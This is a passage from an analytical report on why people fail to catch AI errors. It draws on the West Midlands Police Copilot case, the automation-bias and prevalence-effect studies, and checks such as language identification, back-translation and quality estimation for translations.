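Poor records also obscured the source of the force's disputed claims about Amsterdam, a much more important part of the case. Maccabi's visit to play Ajax there in November 2024 had led to serious violence. A chief inspector from West Midlands Police discussed it with Dutch commanders on 1 October 2025, in an online meeting that nobody recorded. The chief inspector took notes by hand, typed them into an email eight days later, and did not keep the originals. Guildford told MPs that the disputed claims came from this conversation, but the committee later saw confidential evidence that some of them came from Copilot. Without the original notes, it is hard to establish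 which claims came from the Dutch police and which came from Copilot.

### How much the invented match mattered

Guildford argued that the match had "no material impact" on the report. The passage that Mann read out supports him, because it gave a date and an opponent but mentioned no trouble. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found that the 16 October briefing did not include the new errors in the later report. The group had therefore advised a ban before it received the document with the false match.

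O'Hara pointed out that the force was still planning to admit Maccabi's supporters when officers first heard about the match in September. This makes it unlikely that anyone searched for it to justify a ban.

The nonexistent match may still have had some influence on the ban. Cooke noted that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, even if they did not mention them aloud. The group also used the report when it reconsidered the ban on 24 October. But without the West Ham passage, the case for the ban would have looked almost the same.

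Other information from Copilot may have mattered more than the false fixture. On 10 October, six days before the first decision, the gold commander wrote to the group's chair about Amsterdam. The committee found that some of the questionable information in that letter came from an AI search. According to Roberts, Amsterdam was the "tipping point" in the force's decision, so false claims about it could have done far more damage. The committee has not published the evidence that would show which claims came from the search.

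### The other inaccuracies and confirmation bias

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report for the 24 October meeting. The false match was one, and most of the others concerned Amsterdam:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | The Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
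| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, plus damage to other taxis |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

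The remaining claim was that more than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli army. Cooke found that the force had merged several sources and wrongly presented the result as fact.

People could have made many of these errors without AI. Guildford described the figure of 5,000 officers as the silver commander's "professional assumption" about the whole operation. The Dutch commanders, however, remembered using that number for a different match, in Paris. Mann thought somebody had arrived at the figure of 500 to 600 fans by adding about 400 people in a casino to a much smaller group involved in the trouble.

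Besides the nonexistent match, there were seven errors, and all of them made the disorder or Maccabi's supporters look worse. If each error had been equally likely to make them look better or worse, the chance of all seven making them look worse would be (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. This is only a rough guide, because several errors may share a source and Cooke did not claim to list them all. But the pattern is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

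Cooke's explanation was confirmation bias, which *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) described as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming existing beliefs. Cooke concluded that it affected both what the force told the group and how strongly it argued, and the committee agreed with him. According to the Home Secretary's statement in Westminster Brief, the force had asked Dutch police about Maccabi but not police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where the club had played more recently and more peacefully.

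Confirmation bias explains the Amsterdam errors better than it explains the origin of the West Ham match, because the force found the match before it favoured a ban. The bias may help explain why nobody questioned the match afterwards. Automation bias could explain why the intelligence manager believed Copilot, but there is no published account of what the manager was thinking.

The decision had other causes too. The force had intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against Maccabi's supporters, and there had been serious disorder when Legia Warsaw's fans came to Aston Villa in 2023. In a review, the UK Football Policing Unit judged that the two "least-worst" options were to admit fewer away fans or to keep the ban subject to talks with the government, according to Rayo's *Decision to ban Israel fans from Aston Villa fixture 'not politically-influenced'*. So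 police specialists thought a ban could be defensible, although they may have relied on the force's account of Amsterdam.

Two councillors who had campaigned against the match also sat on the Safety Advisory Group, and the committee could not rule out political influence. Neither the committee nor Cooke found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the decision. But the committee found that the force had failed to consult Birmingham's Jewish community early enough and had badly damaged that community's trust. Middle East Eye criticised Cooke's preliminary report for including no voices from the city's Muslim community.

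### What happened afterwards

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced on 14 January that she no longer had confidence in Guildford (Carey, 2026, *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Guildford had apologised for the error, and he retired that month, complaining of a "political and media frenzy" (Local Government Lawyer). The force apologised after the committee published its report in February (Linnecar and Lithgow, 2026, *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*).

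The force also suspended Copilot. Bradley told the Commons that the force had been considering using AI but had not yet authorised it. The lack of permission had not prevented its use in September, so a suspension will work better if the force also blocks the software on its computers.

None of the Home Affairs Committee's five recommendations was about AI. The committee asked the force to promote transparency and attention to detail, and asked the government to consider how much challenge Safety Advisory Groups should provide. In its April 2026 reply, the government promised to explore stronger guidance for these groups. Such guidance could help the groups question the police, but it would not cover how officers should use AI or record that use.

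In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The notices of investigation do not mean that anyone will face disciplinary proceedings. The threat of discipline may make staff more careful with AI, but it could also make them less willing to admit using it. A force that wants accurate records will therefore have to make it safe for staff to disclose mistakes early.

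## Why the people responsible did not notice

The operators in the seven cases missed the faults for different reasons. Anyone with a phone could have discovered that Maccabi Tel Aviv did not play West Ham in November 2023, but only someone who read Yup'ik could have told FEMA that its aid instructions in that language were gibberish. A check works only if someone examines the output, that person has the skill and source material to judge it, and their findings change what happens next. The last column of this table gives the condition that seems to have failed in each case.

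| Case | Operator | Who could have judged the output | Who found the fault | How long it lasted | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish phone line | Washington's licensing department | Anyone who called | A caller and his wife | At least 213 days | Examination, then a route to a fix |
| Disaster-aid documents | FEMA | Readers of Yup'ik or Iñupiaq | Readers in Alaska | Weeks | Skill |
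| Translated Facebook post | Meta | Readers of Kannada and English | The chief minister's office | A few days | Examination |
| False patient summary | A London GP practice | Anyone with the patient's hospital letter | A member of staff, then the patient and a nurse | Unknown | A correction that took effect |
| AI scribes | Clinics and their doctors | The doctor in the room | Patients in England | Unknown | Close examination |
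| Invented sources | Deloitte, for an Australian department | Anyone who looked them up | An academic | About 7 weeks | Examination of the sources |
| Nonexistent match | West Midlands Police | Anyone with a list of results | Readers of a leaked report | 87 days | Examination |

The seven weeks run from the Australian report's due date to the first newspaper questions, and the 87 days run from the Copilot search to the chief constable's admission that the match had not taken place.

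In five of the seven cases, the operator's own staff had what they needed to judge the output or could easily have got it. Only FEMA clearly lacked the skill. Meta presumably employs people who read Kannada but had no reason to show them this post. The table can't show how often internal review fails, because a fault that an operator catches before release rarely becomes public.

### Reviewers who could not judge the output

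FEMA's spokesman thought the Iñupiaq looked odd, but he could not read it, so he had only a suspicion. The Australian contract manager could read Deloitte's footnotes but had no reason to be suspicious when they cited an unfamiliar book. Members of Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group did not know that the West Ham match came from a chatbot, so they could not judge the source.

Knowing the subject only partly protects a reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

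When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong with the image in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because nobody was using a real product.

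### Reviewers who could judge it and let it through

The radiologists showed automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as when a doctor signs a note that lists the wrong drug. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as when a doctor overlooks a symptom that the scribe left out.

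According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may overlook signs of an error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

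The best evidence on edited text comes from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty practising primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edited them as they saw fit. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
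- Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- A reply to a patient with urgent signs of a possible blood clot did not recognise them.
- A reply about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated the illness as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. The doctors had the patient's message, the draft and the medical knowledge to compare them, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain most of the misses.

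The doctors knew that the patients were fictitious, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, although a real working day has more interruptions. The results also don't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

Automation bias is sometimes weaker than this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with members of the American public. Participants made their own identification before seeing any advice, and the researchers counted how often they then switched to a wrong answer that the advice recommended. The rate was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Participants may have been more willing to defend an answer they had already given, whereas the doctors in Biro's simulation started from a finished draft. The study measured only errors of commission, so it can't show how often people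 miss something the system left out.

Careful review also takes time that the software was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison of AI-drafted replies with what doctors would write, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary-care doctors. It reports that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than writing replies themselves. Doctors who expected to save time therefore have a reason to stop reading early.

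Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked the output, for example by comparing it with other material online. But a person who checks everything and a person who remembers checking once could both give that answer. Nearly all the staff in the seven cases could probably have said truthfully that they sometimes checked.

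Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 conversations in which the company's model, Claude, produced a finished item, such as a document or a program, with 8,621 in which it did not. Users who received a finished item were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning. This may be because polished work doesn't seem to need questioning. However, the differences are small, and users may check the work outside the conversation, where Anthropic can't see it.

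### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Fourteen of the 18 drafts in Biro's simulation had no significant error, and the researchers suggested that seeing so many good drafts might have made the doctors less vigilant. The experiment could not test this because the researchers did not vary the number of errors, but research on rare targets supports the suggestion.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and harmless cells. The students practised with feedback and then worked through blocks of 80 images. Before each block, the researchers told them what share of the images were blasts. When only 10% of the images were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. When blasts were more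 common, the students missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Searches of X-rays and airport baggage show the same pattern, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Part of this behaviour is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer notices something slightly odd in a document. Let π be the share of documents that contain an error, and let L be how many times likelier the oddity is in a faulty document than in a sound one. The document is more likely to be faulty than sound only if

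L > (1 − π) / π

Suppose a reviewer flags documents in the way that produces the fewest mistakes overall. If half the documents are faulty, an oddity is reason enough to flag a document when it is at all more likely in a faulty document than in a sound one. If 10% are faulty, the oddity has to be more than 9 times as likely, and if 1% are, more than 99 times. Nearly all the mistakes that remain can be faulty documents the reviewer missed.

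The rule treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong for most of the work in these cases. If a missed error is K times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should divide the right-hand side by K. If 10% of documents contain errors and K is 9, the right-hand side becomes 1, and the reviewer should be as suspicious as if half the documents were faulty. K is far higher than 9 for a prescription, because rereading a medicine's name takes a few seconds and the wrong medicine can kill.

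Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each reviewer independently spots a blast with probability p, the chance that at least two out of three spot it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 48.9%, as in the experiment, the chance is 48.4%. A majority vote does slightly worse than one person because the typical person is more often wrong than right. Epping and colleagues also found in the real data that misses at 10% prevalence rose as they enlarged the group from one student to seven. But larger groups made fewer errors in less extreme conditions. An organisation that investigated every suspicion, instead of taking a vote, would catch more blasts but have more false alarms.

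The students were beginners looking at cells, so the 51.1% figure does not show how many false sentences an expert reading prose, such as a police officer or a doctor, would miss. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size. Nearly a quarter of the drafts in Biro's simulation were faulty, probably a much higher share than in most software people use every day.

### When the operator measures something else

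Figures can reveal a fault that reviewers miss, but the operators in these cases measured or checked other things. Washington's licensing department tracked answered calls, Canada's Translation Bureau published user satisfaction, and DEWR's staff tested the links in Deloitte's footnotes. Studies of AI scribes often report minutes saved.

In Biro's simulation, doctors missed most of the errors planted in the AI's drafts but were still satisfied with the drafts. Afterward, 95% said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. An operator who saw only those answers would have expanded the service.

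Editing figures can mislead in the same way. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, in which researchers often measured the replies by message length or edit distance. Edit distance is the number of changes, usually counted in characters or words, needed to turn the draft into the final message. It doesn't reflect how important a change is, since changing "50 mg" to "500 mg" takes one character and adding a friendly closing line takes dozens. A small edit distance could mean that the drafts were excellent or that nobody read them. Each of Biro's faulty drafts that a doctor sent unchanged would have had an edit distance of zero, the best possible score.

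The same review reports that in pilots at real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they did use. That is a fair reason to hope that practice is safer than the simulation. But the figures don't show whether doctors caught the serious errors, because a doctor who rewrites the greeting and misses the blood clot is also counted as having edited the draft.

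Operators probably prefer these measures because software collects them with no extra work. In the California scribe pilot, the vendor supplied the editing figures. To learn which errors mattered, Taylor and colleagues had to ask busy doctors to sort errors by type and score each from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

### People who saw the fault and could not get it fixed

Maya Edwards posted her first video about the Washington phone line seven months before the department fixed it. It is unclear whether other callers complained to the department or whether anyone there read their complaints.

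Other people were much closer to the decision and still did not affect it. FEMA's spokesman had doubts about the Iñupiaq documents, but they went to newspapers and radio stations anyway. Ontario's evaluators documented errors, including wrong drugs and invented findings, but the scoring gave these very little weight. At West Midlands Police, somebody knew the match came from Copilot while the chief constable was telling MPs that the force did not use AI.

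The people responsible often learned of faults through publicity rather than a complaints process. Meta acted after a chief minister objected, Apple after the BBC did, and Washington after a video went viral. Publicity is a poor substitute for a complaints process because it favours people with an audience. A patient in England who finds a strange diagnosis may not know that software wrote the note, and so has little chance of reporting the fault to anyone who could look for it in other patients' notes.

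The evidence for this explanation comes only from the cases, not from experiments. In most of the cases, it explains why a fault lasted but not why it occurred. For example, a better complaints system would not have stopped FEMA from publishing the documents.

### The dispute over human review

Regulators and vendors rely heavily on a person to check the output. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) examined 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of them directly about scribes. In those 13, the main safeguard against errors was checking by the clinician. One English hospital trust promises in its patient leaflets that clinicians will "always review the notes". Under Australian guidance, the scribe is "not responsible for the notes", and the clinician must confirm that they are "true, accurate, and complete".

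The documents say clinicians should catch invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and reversals such as "does" for "does not", but Atiku found little in them about how long a review should take or what it should involve. NHS England's guidance warns of automation bias but still relies on the people subject to it to catch errors. An English testing report found errors in the summaries of every product tested, and noted that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A doctor who has learned which errors one version tends to make may therefore look for the wrong ones after an update.

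Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for an arrangement in which everyone treats the software's text as a harmless draft until it is signed by a clinician, who then becomes responsible for the software's errors. The study covers officials' written guidance, not what happens in clinics, and some clinics may well give their doctors more time and help than the guidance requires.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight such policies require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, and when the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be watching it. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to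 review, according to a University of Michigan article (Hindi, 2025).

The London case fits this argument closely, because the NHS spokesman blamed human error for false diagnoses that software had written. But blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. The police intelligence manager had specialist training in assessing information and could have looked up the match in a minute.

A reasonable test of blame is whether most competent people in the same position would have caught the error. At least 13 of the 20 doctors in Biro's study missed each planted error, so disciplining any one of them would accomplish little, because a replacement would probably miss it too. Nobody has run an equivalent test on police officers or medical summarisers, so it is hard to say how much blame the individuals in those cases deserve.

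Green wrote before the release of ChatGPT, mainly about software that helps officials make decisions about people. An official often can't tell whether a prediction about someone's future is right, but a doctor can compare a discharge summary with the patient's record, so there is some reason to expect review to work better for text.

### Trials of reviewed discharge summaries

Defenders of human review can cite trials in which doctors corrected AI drafts and other doctors graded the results without knowing who wrote them.

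*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from scratch on matching templates. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts.

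| Document and score | AI draft alone | AI draft edited by a doctor | Doctor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto summaries, overall quality (0–10) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Kyoto referrals, overall quality (0–10) | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seoul notes, correctness (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Seoul notes, completeness (1–5) | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |

In Kyoto, the edited documents were better than both the drafts and the documents doctors wrote alone. The advantage over doctors working alone was statistically significant for referrals but not for summaries. Editing the drafts didn't reliably save time. Only one specialist graded each case, and the hospital had helped develop the software, so a larger independent trial would be useful.

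In Seoul, editing drafts instead of writing notes by hand cut doctors' median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds and produced better notes. Their edits made the drafts more concise on average, but the edited notes scored slightly lower on correctness and completeness than the unedited drafts. The graders often disagreed about correctness, and the gap was no longer significant when Song and colleagues used only each grader's first 50 cases.

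Review is mainly meant to catch harmful errors, but a single one in 50 notes barely changes an average score. Song and colleagues found one invention in the 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. This invention may have been the only error that could hurt somebody. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. Six drafts also left something out, but the doctors had omitted the same item from 58% of their own handwritten versions of those notes, so it was probably not important.

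A randomised trial in heart medicine also supports review. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, Google's medical model. They identified most of the hallucinations, often described them as mild, and made fewer errors overall in their assessments with AMIE's help. But the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists reported, so it would leave out any that looked right to them.

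These results are compatible with Biro's. The Kyoto drafts came from a small, fast model and had many problems, so the doctors had a reason to keep reading. The Seoul drafts were good, and editing them added little on average. Most of Biro's drafts were sound, and the doctors missed most of the planted errors. This suggests that review helps most when drafts visibly need work, but the three studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

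The evidence shows that review can work. It doesn't support policies that require only a signature, because the doctors in the trials had a defined task, the patient's record and a limited number of cases. Green's own proposal is close to this position. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it.

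### Whether better models make review harder

In some hospitals, AI drafts of discharge summaries may already be as good as those doctors write. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors reviewed summaries without knowing who had written them. They approved 92% of the AI versions with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those by clinicians. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study of 292 pairs, found the reverse. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the doctors'.

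Neither comparison shows whether a doctor would catch the errors that remain. A doctor's willingness to sign a summary doesn't show that it is accurate, either. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and much smaller evaluation at Imperial, doctors said they would sign eight of nine test summaries, five of them after minor changes. They rated the clinical section of two of the nine as inaccurate, so they were willing to sign at least one of those two, perhaps after correcting it.

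Better models make fewer errors, but if reviewers catch a smaller share of them, the benefit shrinks. If somebody reviews every document and every correction takes effect, the earlier formula for errors that get through shrinks to N × e × (1 − d). Here are some invented figures for 10,000 documents:

| Model and reviewers | Error rate (e) | Chance of spotting an error (d) | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
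| Older model, ordinary reviewers | 10% | 35% | 650 |
| Older model, excellent reviewers | 10% | 95% | 50 |
| Newer model, less alert reviewers | 1% | 40% | 60 |
| Newer model, reviewers who catch nothing | 1% | 0% | 100 |

The newer model does worse only if the reviewers were excellent to begin with. At most 35% of Biro's doctors spotted any given planted error. If that is typical, a model that makes over 35% fewer errors will result in fewer getting through, even if reviewers stop catching any. On numbers alone, better models should usually help.

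The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a newer model may have stopped misspelling medicines, an error a pharmacist would probably notice, while still sometimes mistaking a dangerous illness for a stomach bug. If an operator also uses the better model for twenty times as many documents, the 60 errors in the third row become 1,200. The operator may also cut back on review because reviewers have stopped finding errors.

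The idea that better writing makes errors harder to catch is mostly a guess. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Potts and Sudhof compared older and newer models by counting users' reactions in conversations, not errors that a reviewer had missed. The evidence for the prevalence effect comes from experiments on images. None of these studies gave the same reviewers drafts from an older and a newer model and then counted the harmful errors left in the final versions.

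## Which checks catch these failures

Some checks depend very little on anyone's alertness, because they show the evidence of a failure to a person or a simple program that can recognise it. Each check catches only some failures. For example, calling a Spanish-language phone line reveals if it is using English, but can't show whether a patient has diabetes.

### Output in the wrong language

The simplest check is to call the line, or open the web page, in every language after every change. Reporters confirmed the Washington fault this way, according to OPB. Testing all ten of the department's languages would have taken about half an hour, assuming three minutes a call. Suppliers sometimes update their software without telling customers, so it makes sense to repeat the check every month or so even if the organisation has changed nothing.

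A test call won't catch the wrong language if the tester can't tell it from the right one. Most English speakers would notice English on a Khmer option, but few would notice Lao. A test call can also easily miss a fault that affects only some calls.

Software can check for those faults by identifying the language of every output. *OLA* (2026), a study of models that receive requests in mixed languages, splits each answer into sentences, labels the language of each with a tool called fastText, and takes the most common label as the language of the whole answer. An answer with six Spanish sentences and four English ones would pass as Spanish. The test is deliberately lenient because a good answer may keep some English names and technical terms. A benefits office would probably want an alert for any full sentence in the wrong language.

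These tools are less accurate than their reputation suggests. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked more than 80 people to label web text in languages they knew, and then tested eight language-identification tools. They scored each tool by F1, which combines the share of a language's lines that the tool finds with the share of its labels that are right. A perfect score is 100. They also compared GPT-5 with GlotLID, the best of the eight, on a mixture of web text and older test sets:

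| Languages | GlotLID (F1) | GPT-5 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 76 languages that most of the tools cover | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| African languages | 90.6 | 66.6 |
| 1,351 languages | 90.0 | 70.3 |

A general language model was nearly as good as the dedicated tool, GlotLID, at identifying common languages and much worse for the others. But GlotLID's scores overstate its accuracy, because the test sets include Bible passages, which also make up most of its training text for many small languages. On the new web text alone, GlotLID averaged 68.6 across the languages it covers. A tool can't identify a language it doesn't cover, so an operator should check its list of languages before relying on it.

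Closely related languages need a separate test. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) found that a high overall score is not enough to show that a tool can tell similar languages apart. An operator that publishes in Central Yup'ik would want to also test the tool on Siberian Yupik, since the two were mixed up on the US voter registration form.

Running this check on the audio of a phone line could have missed the fault in Washington. In *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, Bafna and Wiesner (2025) tested a widely used model for identifying spoken languages. In one collection of English recordings, its accuracy fell from 87.6% for British, American and Canadian accents to under 60% for foreign ones. In another, when the model misidentified Dutch-accented English, it usually chose Dutch. The Washington voice was synthetic, so the result may not apply to it, but a model like this could easily have labelled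 the accented English as Spanish, and the line would have passed the check.

Checking the text is safer. Before a change takes effect, a program can identify the language of each prompt and stop the change if that language differs from the language of the voice that will read it. This works only if the prompts are long enough. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues discarded lines of fewer than ten characters because identifying their language was often meaningless.

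### Review by a qualified reader

For an unfaithful translation, the most dependable check is a person who reads both languages well and compares the translation with its source. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators scored hospital instructions without knowing whether AI or another professional had translated them. The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections per language and counted those with an error that could affect a patient's care:

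| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

A hospital that checked only the Spanish translations would have had no warning about the Somali ones. The Spanish result is consistent with *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), in which Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters examined 100 translations by Claude Sonnet and judged them accurate.

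Twenty of the professionals' 34 complete sets of Chinese instructions also had at least one error that could affect care, so a human translation needs a second reader too.

The strength of a translation check depends on who reads the translation and what they are given. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, the researchers gave each reviewer the English as well as the translation and did not say which AI tool had produced it. They chose medical translators, who work in writing, over medical interpreters, who work in speech. A hospital gets a much weaker check if it asks a bilingual receptionist to glance at a leaflet.

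This check is expensive. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), a study of farm machinery manuals, points out that a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers who understand the machine. Manufacturers rarely have them. AI can translate the whole manual within hours, so checking is now the slow part.

### How an error can vanish on the return trip

Back-translation lets someone who reads only English do part of the checking. Software translates the output back into English, and the reader compares it with the original. This takes almost no effort and can expose errors. In the Kansas traffic stop, back-translation turned the trooper's request to search the car into "Can I find the car?"

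It can also hide a mistake. A shortened version of the Canadian security notice about bins could make the round trip like this:

- English source: "Put your keys in the bin." (The writer means a tray.)
- French translation: "Mettez vos clés dans la poubelle." (The reader sees a garbage can.)
- Back into English: "Put your keys in the bin."

The two English sentences match exactly because "bin" can have either meaning. This translation back into English is an illustration, and a system that tends to use American English might write "trash" and reveal the mistake.

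Somers (2005) recorded a case in which Babelfish, an early translation website, turned the idiom "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then translated that back into English as "tit for tat". Somers also described how a good translation can look bad after the round trip, because translating back adds errors and even two human translators would not reproduce the original word for word.

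A better translation system can hide more errors. Oksanen used a test set of translated passages in 24 languages, most with a single planted error. One error changed a service interval from 30 hours to 300, and another turned "switch off" into "switch on". Oksanen had a small language model translate the passages back into English, before and after training it on the same manufacturer's manuals. Training raised the model's translation scores, but many errors that had been visible in its English translations before training no longer were. The problem was worst for errors that weakened an obligation by changing "must" to "should" or "may".

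The likely reason is that manuals reuse text. In the two manuals that Oksanen used for testing, 69% and 42% of the text also appeared word for word in the training manuals. A model trained on many copies of the correct English sentence may produce it again, even when the translation it is given means something else. An organisation that has trained a translator on its own documents, as Canada did with GCtranslate, would be wise to use a different system to translate the text back.

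Numbers can be checked by comparing the two versions directly. Oksanen also tried a simple program that did this for numbers and units. It caught the planted changes but also flagged some harmless rewording.

### What doctors did with quality estimates

Quality estimation automatically scores a translation against its source text, without needing a human translation for comparison. Developers usually train the scoring model on translations that people have rated. The model is fast enough to run on every output, but a score like 0.08 means little to a doctor deciding whether to give a patient the translated leaflet.

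In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to help doctors judge machine translations. They showed 65 doctors who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from emergency department instructions, translated into Chinese by Google Translate. The doctors first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then 30 of them saw the sentences again with a quality estimate, expressed as one of three descriptions, such as "consistent with the source". The other 35 saw a back-translation into English. Three bilingual doctors had already judged every translation for accuracy and potential harm.

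The researchers scored each decision by the doctor's confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5:

score = average of (+c/5 for a right decision, −c/5 for a wrong one)

A confident mistake therefore costs more than a hesitant one. On this measure, quality estimates helped significantly and back-translation did not. But the results for harmful translations went the other way. These are the shares of doctors who made the right decision about four of them:

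| Instruction | Possible harm | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The estimates were part of the problem. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate or greater risk of harm, but the software gave only two of these its worst rating. It gave five the middle rating and two the best. Back-translation helped the doctors see when something was wrong, but helped them less in recognising good translations. The choice between estimates and back-translation therefore depends on how much worse it is to hand over a harmful translation than to hold back a good one, and in an emergency department it is usually much worse.

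Doctors who had used quality estimates rated their confidence in using the system at work at an average of 2.6 out of 5, while those who had used back-translation gave Google Translate 1.6. A hospital that chose a tool by asking its doctors could therefore end up with quality estimates, which let more harmful errors through.

The translations and the scoring model are now old, and the sample deliberately included difficult sentences, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often translations go wrong today. Its findings about how people use the two aids are probably more durable.

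Operators can also use a quality score to choose which translations a human reads. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 3,000 English translations of Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their risk of error. Sending the riskiest 20% to a reader would have caught 67% of the major errors when the ranking used back-translation, and 71% with a cheaper method that looked for unfamiliar source text and disagreement between translations. A random 20% would have caught about 20%. About three-quarters of the translations sent for review had no major error, but the extra reading seems worthwhile. The sample deliberately included many risky passages, so the ranking might do less well on ordinary work.

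### Asking questions about a translation

People who can't read a translation often accept it because they have no alternative. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* found that users who didn't know both languages relied too much on translations they weren't especially confident in, because they had no way to evaluate them.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed a method for such users. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence and writes about three questions that the sentence answers. It then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. For a sentence in the minutes of a meeting, the result might look like this:

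| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
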